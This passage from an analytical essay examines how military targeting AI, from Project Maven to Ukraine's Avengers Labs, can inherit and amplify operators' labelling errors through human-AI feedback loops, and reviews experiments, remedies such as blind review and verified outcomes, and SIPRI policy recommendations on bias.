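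The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images for the American government, took over this side of Maven in 2023. NGA (2024) invited bids for a labelling contract worth up to $708 million and lasting up to seven years, partly to support Maven. The training data consists of at least 4 million images labelled by humans, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*.

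NGA also wants to use more of its own analysts' work. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists among the agency's aims converting analysts' structured observations into labels better and getting more feedback from analysts to models. Analysts know far more about military equipment than online workers do, but they write their observations for another purpose, and the conversion can lose information. If an analyst reports a "possible launcher" and the dataset stores "launcher", the model is trained on a label that is more certain than the analyst's report.

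CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that Maven's computer-vision models mark potential targets in live video with yellow boxes, and that human analysts remain responsible for reviewing the boxes. It is unclear from this account whether developers train later models on these reviews. If they do, they need to know which boxes the analysts examined and which they accepted without examining.

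### Combat footage from Ukraine

Ukraine is the clearest public example of combat recordings being used to develop working weapons. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian defence ministry's Avengers Labs platform holds more than 5 million annotated video frames, mostly from the DELTA battle-management system. More than 30 Ukrainian companies train models on the platform, and three of the resulting products are already used on the battlefield, according to LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026) ("British defence companies will get access to the Ukrainian AI platform Avengers Labs").

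One result is a detection system that processes over 100,000 drone video streams a month. Interfax-Ukraine's *Українські оборонні компанії тренуватимуть власний ШІ на платформі Avengers Labs* ("Ukrainian defence companies will train their own AI on the Avengers Labs platform") reports the ministry's claim that the system detects 70 per cent of all enemy targets in real time. Checking that figure requires a complete list of the targets. If 100 vehicles are present, annotators find 80 of them and the model finds 56 of those 80, the model scores 70 per cent against the annotators' list but has found only 56 per cent of the vehicles. Well-camouflaged vehicles that both the annotators and the model missed would not lower its score.

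The 70 per cent figure also doesn't measure how often the system marks something that isn't a target. The head of one company that used the platform claims a rate of false signals below 5 per cent, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, which relays a New York Times report. That rate comes from training, and the system may perform worse in a new place. If the rate means that the model wrongly marks 5 per cent of civilian vehicles, a drone that passes 200 civilian vehicles and 5 military ones would produce about ten false alarms.

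The public descriptions of Avengers Labs leave out who annotated the frames and how often anyone checked the labels against what the objects turned out to be. They list tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones, but not civilian vehicles. The platform may contain some, but a model needs many examples to learn to tell a farmer's pickup truck from an army's.

Under Britain's agreement with Ukraine, up to a dozen British companies will be able to train models inside a secure system without downloading or directly accessing the footage. To protect Ukrainian soldiers, the ministry removes identifying details and delays the release of footage. The access restriction also protects them, but it may prevent companies from checking the labels for patterns of errors. This matters more if the models are used for more than guiding drones. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for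 target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes a defence source as saying that Britain may use the data for "decision support and target identification functions".

Other collections leave similar questions open. The American company Enabled Intelligence, which also won NGA's large labelling contract, sells labels for over half a million hours of Ukrainian drone footage. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, stressed to DefenseScoop that the footage is real, not simulated, but did not disclose where it came from (*Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’*, 2026). Real footage can still be labelled incorrectly, and a buyer who doesn't know which units filmed it can't easily judge what they tended to film or leave out.

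The Ukrainian system OCHI comes closer to recording how operators act. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, said in Reuters' *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models* that it had collected two million hours of video from more than 15,000 drone crews. Its developers built it to give commanders a view of the battlefield and only later began storing the video. Dmitriev suggested that software could learn from the video which flight paths and angles work best for weapons. The video shows where a drone went but not what its operator knew or intended, so a model trained on it might copy a detour that the operator made only to avoid jamming that day.

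### Learning from a game instead of operators

One way to avoid copying operators' errors is to train the model without their decisions. *The American Way of Swarm* (Schuety and Will, 2018), a thesis by two US Air Force officers at the Naval Postgraduate School, proposed training drone swarms through computer wargames. The program started with 100 roughly random sets of rules for how the drones should respond to their surroundings and to one another. It tested these rules in a game about defending a base, kept and combined the most successful ones, and repeated this over a very large number of games. Against a standard simulated attacker, average damage to the base was 78 to 82 per cent lower with the trained swarm than with the untrained one.

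Schuety and Will contrasted their method with OFFSET, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA in which people devise swarm tactics in a virtual-reality game. They doubted that enough people would stay interested, and thought it would take too long to repeat the process whenever the drones changed. They were encouraged by AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games.

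A swarm trained this way doesn't learn from operators' recorded decisions, so it can't copy their mistakes, but it depends on the people who design the game. If the score counts only damage to the base, the winning rules may make the drones attack everything that approaches, including a civilian aircraft that strays into the area. The designer's omission would then affect every drone, much as a shared labelling error does. Schuety and Will tested their swarm only in simulation and left field tests for later research.

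Feldman and colleagues prefer to keep people in the training. They propose that "mentors" train a system for a particular deployment, so that its operators can trace a recommendation back to someone whose judgment they know. Developers would then feed what the system learns into later models. This would make a mistake easier to trace, but a mentor's consistent mistakes would still spread to everyone who used the system. Feldman and colleagues argue for the idea in their paper but do not test it.

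### Copying a person on purpose

One goal of DARPA's In the Moment programme is for an algorithm to agree with a particular person. The programme deals with difficult decisions on which experts disagree, and its published studies concern medical triage, where medics decide which casualty to treat first. DARPA (2022) planned to give trusted people and an algorithm the same scenarios and compare their responses. According to DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the hypothesis is that people will be more willing to delegate such decisions to an algorithm that can decide as they do.

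The researchers describe people by attributes such as fairness, aversion to risk and moral desert, the idea that a patient's conduct should affect their treatment. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) tested language models on triage scenarios involving these attributes. Suitable data were scarce, so the researchers mainly steered the models with written instructions instead of training them on recorded decisions. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), one of two patients is a thief, and the unadjusted model treats him first because his injuries are more serious. A model set to give moral desert more weight might choose the other patient.

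McVay, de Visser and colleagues studied 64 military medical staff in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. The participants first made triage decisions themselves, then rated how much they trusted AI systems whose decisions matched their own to varying degrees. They trusted closer matches more, though the correlation was only about 0.2. When they had to delegate to one of two systems, they chose the matching one over an unadjusted one 85 per cent of the time.

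One attribute in this study is how much a medic favours patients from their own unit. The programme treats this as a trait for the software to match, not an error to correct. That makes some sense where experts disagree about the right decision, but whether a pickup truck belongs to an army is a question of fact. Anyone who applied the method to targeting would have to separate questions of fact from judgments about acceptable risk. Otherwise, operators might put the most trust in a model that shares their mistakes.

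### Whether anyone has measured this in a weapon

There is good reason to expect weapons to inherit their operators' biases, but no public account of these programmes reports how much bias a weapon has inherited. Armed forces may have measured this in secret. Feldman and colleagues warn that biases in training data emerge in a system's behaviour and become more dangerous in a weapon, but the study they cite for this concerned gender stereotypes in text.

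A developer could measure this copying by training one model on the operators' labels and a second, otherwise identical model on verified labels for the same images, then testing both on new objects whose identity is certain. If the first model repeatedly made the operators' characteristic errors and the second did not, the operators' labels would be the likely cause. Finding that operators and a model fail on the same images is not enough, because a camouflaged truck could fool both without the model having copied anyone.

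Getting verified labels is the difficult part. A force can park its own tanks and trucks on a test range and film them from every angle, but it is much harder to establish who owned each of several thousand pickup trucks that a drone filmed near the front.

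## How operators and models reinforce each other's errors, and what can be done

A model that learned errors from operators can pass those errors on to the next operators, whose decisions then train the next model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a model feedback loop, defined as a case in which a model's training or validation data depends on decisions that followed from the model's earlier predictions. Developers use validation data to check a model, so the loop can also corrupt the data that should reveal the problem.

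### One turn of the loop

Suppose a model has wrongly learned that civilian pickup trucks with roof racks are military, and it flags 100 of them, each with 60 per cent confidence.

1. The model marks each truck as a military vehicle on an operator's screen.
2. The operators are used to the model being right, so they approve 90 flags and reject 10.
3. The system stores the 90 approvals as military vehicles that a human has confirmed.
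4. Developers train the next model on these records. If it has no other examples of such trucks and learns how often each label occurs, it will be 90 per cent confident that they are military.
5. The next operators see the higher confidence and reject only 5 flags in 100, so the model after that will be 95 per cent confident.

Nobody has learned anything new about the trucks in the meantime. The confidence comes entirely from people agreeing with the machine.

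Now suppose that other people label the same 100 images without seeing the flags, and get 30 per cent of them wrong.

| | Reviewers see the flag | Reviewers do not see the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian trucks labelled military | 90 | 30 |
| Next model's confidence that such a truck is military | 90% | 30% |
| Next model's answer | Military | Civilian |

Even these mediocre reviewers break the loop, because most of them are right about most of the trucks. They would do worse if all 30 of their errors involved trucks with canvas covers, because the model could learn that pattern instead.

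*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes the American delegation to the United Nations talks as saying that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little judgment, if any.

The loop also affects which objects get into the data. If the model never flags a certain kind of launcher, no operator reviews one, and the next dataset contains no new examples of it. If commanders send more drones to villages where the model has found targets before, those villages will produce more flags and approvals, while other places gradually disappear from the data.

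### Glickman and Sharot's experiments

The best-known test of such a loop comes from psychology. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) reports experiments with 1,401 people. In the main one, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The researchers made the faces by blending sad and happy expressions, so they knew the right answers. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53 per cent of the time.

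The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new groups. It chose "more sad" 65 per cent of the time, turning a bias of 3 percentage points into one of 15. When they trained it on the correct answers instead, it was 96 per cent accurate and had almost no bias.

Then 50 new people did the task alone and chose "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. For the next 300 groups, they gave an answer, saw the model's and could change their own. Their initial answers, given before they saw the model's, shifted from 51 per cent "more sad" in the first of six blocks to 61 per cent in the last. They were adopting the model's bias in their own judgment, which is worse than occasionally giving in to the model's answer.

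Participants did not become more biased when they saw answers from other people instead of the model. Those people had studied the first participants' answers, and they chose "more sad" 55 per cent of the time. Participants changed their answer in 33 per cent of disagreements with the model but only 11 per cent of disagreements with a person. Part of this difference came from the label "AI", because the model had less influence when the researchers presented its answers as a person's.

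The model amplified the bias because the labels were noisy. The participants were right only 63 per cent of the time, so the model often couldn't predict their answers well from the faces, and it could improve its score by choosing the slightly more common answer. The researchers confirmed this with two artificial sets of labels, one nearly accurate and one random, both with a bias of 3 points. A model trained on the nearly accurate set had a bias of 3 points, while one trained on the random set classified every group as sad. Random errors can therefore amplify a small bias in the labels. For a weapon, the danger is greatest with blurred or distant objects, because operators are often guessing.

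Much of the original bias came from participants' early decisions. They chose "more sad" 57 per cent of the time in the first quarter of the task and 52 per cent after that. Leaving out the first quarter would have reduced the bias in the training data from 3.1 to 1.9 percentage points. Armed forces could keep trainees' early decisions out of their training data.

In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. An algorithm that overestimated the percentage by about 25 points raised people's own average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two algorithms had equal influence by the researchers' measures, but participants believed the biased one had influenced them less. Operators may therefore be unable to report that a faulty model has changed their judgment.

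Glickman and Sharot call the process a snowball effect, but they tested only one round of it. They did not retrain the model on responses from the people it had influenced, and they did not establish how long the influence lasts. Soldiers may also respond differently from online volunteers. The West Point cadets changed their answers about as often in response to a human as to an AI, and the Israeli soldiers approved strikes more readily when the information came from a human.

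### Related experiments

Vicente and Matute (2023) found in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* that people can keep making a machine's errors after they stop using it. In their first experiment, 169 students classified images of invented tissue samples. A simulated AI gave half of them advice that was always wrong for one kind of sample and right for the rest. These students misclassified, on average, 2.2 of the ten samples of that kind, compared with 0.7 for students without advice. In a later experiment, people who had worked with the AI went on making its errors when they classified samples alone.

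In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) tested 782 people in four experiments on first impressions. Recommendations based on gender stereotypes made people's judgments more stereotyped, while recommendations that contradicted the stereotypes reversed the bias. This supports the idea that models change people's judgments in either direction, but it is not a replication of the face experiment.

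People may resist only obvious errors. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) cites hiring experiments in which participants copied a moderately biased system's racial preferences almost exactly and resisted only when the bias was extreme. It also claims that biases compound with each generation of models, which can happen but depends on what people do with the model's output.

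### When the loop improves the model

In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) work out when such a loop makes answers better and when it makes them worse. Let U be the quality of a model's answers and U + δ the quality of the answers people give with its help. If the next model learns those answers perfectly, its own answers will have quality U + δ. The process stops when δ reaches zero, meaning that people no longer change the quality of the answers.

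Suppose a model is right in 80 per cent of cases and operators raise this to 84. The next model, trained on their decisions, starts at 84, operators raise it to 86, and so on. If the operators instead lower the figure to 78, because they approve the model's errors and overrule some of its correct answers, the next model starts at 78 and may decline further. In both cases the new model agrees perfectly with the operators' labels, so a developer who measures only this agreement can't tell whether accuracy has risen or fallen.

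Sühr and colleagues tested part of this theory on 1,408 people, who each solved ten puzzles about packing the most valuable items within a weight limit. A model suggested solutions, and people improved on them at many levels of quality. The researchers did not retrain the model in rounds, but they estimated that repeated retraining would settle at about 92 per cent of the best possible value. Some people submitted solutions worse than the suggestion, even though they could easily compare the values of the two. A weapon operator usually has no such values to compare, so the packing result is probably too optimistic for targeting.

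### Similar operators may share errors

When a force selects operators with the same test and trains them in the same doctrine, each may make fewer errors, but they may all make the same ones. Suppose each member of a carefully selected group mislabels the same 10 per cent of civilian vehicles, while each member of a more varied group mislabels 20 per cent, independently of the others.

Individually, members of the selected group are better operators than members of the varied group. But if five people label each vehicle and the majority decides, the selected group still mislabels 10 per cent of vehicles, while the varied group mislabels about 6 per cent. With nine people, the varied group's error rate falls to 2 per cent. The force should therefore put the selected group at the consoles and use a wider range of people to label the recordings.

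The example exaggerates the contrast, because errors in real groups are neither identical nor fully independent. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. In a million tests, two or more versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Some cases are probably hard for everyone, so even varied operators will share some errors.

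Operators with similar test scores don't necessarily make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are more likely to come from common doctrine, as with the Patriot crews who all learned to engage early, or from using the same machine. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, cite research in which people who corrected a machine's labels made more systematic errors, while people who labelled without help made more random ones. They also warn that agreement between reviewers may overstate quality if all of them saw the same suggestion.

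In one experiment, 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Workers with favourable attitudes to AI missed more of its errors. If such people are more likely to apply for jobs supervising autonomous weapons, their approvals could train the next model to treat some errors as correct.

Selecting sceptics would not solve this. They were more accurate overall, but four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, and sceptics also rejected more of the correct ones. If a weapon's software makes 5 errors in 1,000 recommendations, an operator who wrongly rejects 1 per cent more of the correct ones will make about 10 extra errors, which is more than the 5 they could prevent by catching every software error.

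### Remedies

In a **blind second review**, someone labels the recording without seeing the model's flag or the operator's decision. This suits datasets better than live engagements, because a missile crew can't wait for it. It needs extra people, though a force could review only a random sample and use the results to estimate how often operators follow wrong flags. But Vicente and Matute's results suggest that people who have recently used the model may still repeat its errors, so some reviewers should be people who have never worked with it. Blind review also can't reveal an error that all the reviewers learned from the same recognition manual.

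Developers can use test cases with known answers to measure how reliable operators' approvals are. Suppose 80 per cent of a model's flags are correct, and operators in these tests approve 98 per cent of correct flags and 90 per cent of false ones. An approved flag then has an 81 per cent chance of being correct, barely higher than before the review. If blind reviewers approved 90 per cent of correct flags and 30 per cent of false ones, the chance would be 92 per cent. Developers could store these probabilities instead of treating every approval as certain.

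This works only if the test cases are as difficult as real ones. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people correctly handled 82 per cent of suggestions that contained a spelling or digit error, but only 31 per cent of those that broke the rules for what counted as a valid figure. A test with mostly easy errors would have made the reviewers look far more reliable than they were. Developers also have to keep the test cases out of the training data, or the model may memorise them.

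**Keeping disagreements** means storing every person's answer instead of one final label. If seven people call a truck military and three call it civilian, a model can learn a probability of 70 per cent that it is military, and the software can refer similar trucks to a person. If the dataset records only "military", the model cannot learn that people disagreed. This remedy needs several independent opinions on each image and fails when everyone makes the same mistake. When a human on the loop does not intervene, that should not count as an opinion.

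The interface can also discourage disagreement. Beck and colleagues required some workers to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and those workers rejected fewer suggestions, whether right or wrong. The effect on overall accuracy was small and inconsistent. Still, a force that asks operators to justify rejections but not approvals should expect too many approvals in its data. Paying for accuracy is not an easy fix, since bonuses didn't improve performance in this experiment or in Sühr and colleagues'.

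**Statistical models of annotator reliability** use the pattern of agreement among annotators to estimate how often each one errs, and give more weight to those who seem reliable. An influential method published by the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene in 1979 can identify a careless annotator without any known answers, provided that several people label the same images. It can fail badly when annotators share an error. If four operators learned that trucks with roof racks are military and a fifth knows this is wrong, the method will tend to rate the fifth as unreliable. Adding some images with verified labels would help correct this.

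**Verified outcomes** come closest to the ground truth. Sühr and colleagues recommend that hospitals have outside experts confirm diagnoses or follow up patients before training a model on the diagnoses, or at least train only on those they are confident about. An army could examine footage and wreckage after a strike. It would also have to follow some rejected targets to avoid the selective labels problem. The investigator should not know the original label, since someone who expects a launcher may see one in the wreckage. In the roof rack example, adding 200 verified images of civilian trucks to the 100 that operators had reviewed would reduce the share with a military label from 90 to 30 per cent.

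**Simulation** can train a model on results instead of human choices, as Schuety and Will did with their drone swarm. This requires a simulator that resembles the battlefield and a score that penalises harm to civilians. The feedback loop can return if the designers use the old model's confirmed detections to decide what enemy vehicles look like. The simulated enemy would then drive pickup trucks with roof racks, and the new model would be rewarded for destroying them.

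Most of these remedies fail when everyone relies on the same wrong source. The best combination is probably to review a random sample blind and verify a smaller set of cases, because verification can catch errors that the blind reviewers share. Reliability models and stored disagreements can then help extend the results to the rest of the data.

### Weapons that keep learning

Between scheduled updates, developers have a chance to find bad labels before they affect a weapon. A weapon that keeps learning in use may remove that chance. If it treats each approved strike as a correct example, the weapon and its operator could reinforce each other's errors several times in one deployment.

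Testing also becomes harder, because the rigorous checks and realistic trials that American policy has required since 2012 cover only the version tested. If 40 drones each update their own model daily for a month, they could produce 1,200 new versions, and a certificate issued at the start would apply only to the original. Testers could run every new version through a fixed set of cases to see whether it fails any that earlier versions passed, but they couldn't list in advance everything it might learn.

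An enemy can exploit this. As Areej points out in Homeland Security Newswire, camouflage, deception and electronic warfare can distort the data from which an adaptive weapon learns. For example, an enemy could put military markings on civilian trucks until the weapon learned to attack trucks of that kind, with or without markings. Areej calls for limits on where adaptive weapons operate, continuous monitoring and a reliable way to switch them off. Monitoring and switching off both require a radio link. Areej adds that the weapons in the recent Ukrainian and Russian cases were not yet adapting to battlefield data.

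Freezing the model has its own drawback because wars change the places where weapons operate. People flee, travel by different routes and suffer injuries. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) cites figures showing that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent during a conflict. A model trained on pre-war data might fail to recognise many of these people. If developers updated the model often and tested each update before release, it could keep up with such changes without learning unchecked.

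### Policy on bias in military AI

SIPRI's figures come from its August 2025 report *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, the most detailed recent policy study, which draws on five interviews and a February 2025 workshop with 15 experts. In March 2024, nine states, including Germany, Canada and Mexico, had submitted a working paper on bias in autonomous weapons to the United Nations talks (cited in an earlier background paper, SIPRI 2024). But Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, observe that debates often mention bias without discussing in depth how it causes harm.

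SIPRI defines bias as an unintended and unfair tendency for or against certain people or groups, which is narrower than systematic error. A model that mistakes a rare type of van for a missile launcher makes a systematic error but is not necessarily biased. It may also be biased if most drivers of such vans belong to one ethnic minority. SIPRI gives the example of software that treats groups of young men with weapons as fighters and so misclassifies men who are hunting or firing guns at a celebration. Software can also fail to detect civilians, for instance if it estimates their number from phone activity where few people own phones.

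The law of armed conflict requires forces to attack only military targets, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take all feasible precautions, though it does not mention bias. SIPRI argues that a state can breach the duty to take precautions through negligence alone. Whether it has done so depends largely on whether someone should have foreseen the error. If a force's own tests show that operators approve nine in ten wrongly flagged targets, it would struggle to argue that the resulting attacks were unforeseeable. It is less clear whether the law's separate ban on discrimination covers the choice of targets as well as the treatment of prisoners and others in a state's power.

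SIPRI concludes that nobody can remove bias entirely and recommends limiting its effects. Developers should use data that represents the place where the weapon will operate, and operators should know how people labelled that data. Most of the experts favoured keeping autonomous weapons out of populated areas and limiting their targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, because judging people by their behaviour is especially prone to bias. These limits would protect civilians even if the model had inherited undetected errors.

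SIPRI acknowledges that other proposals have drawbacks. Collecting representative data can mean putting the local population under more surveillance. Some technical experts doubt that anyone can adequately audit a machine-learning system. Training operators to detect bias may overload them in a fast engagement. Because of the loop, the model may also already have changed what looks normal to them. SIPRI also recommends more diverse development teams, including the people who label data. This fits the argument about shared errors, but SIPRI supports it with expert opinion, not a measured improvement in labels.

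In October 2025, SIPRI and Germany held a United Nations event on the subject alongside the General Assembly's disarmament committee. Ray Acheson of the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will said there that AI amplifies human bias as well as copying it (*Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, 2025). The experiments on faces support this claim when labels are noisy, though not for every model.

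Ireland has proposed that future rules on autonomous weapons include positive obligations concerning bias. The United Nations experts in Geneva could make such an obligation specific by requiring forces to record whether a person saw the model's recommendation before labelling a target. Without that record, developers can't tell independent human judgments from the model's answers.
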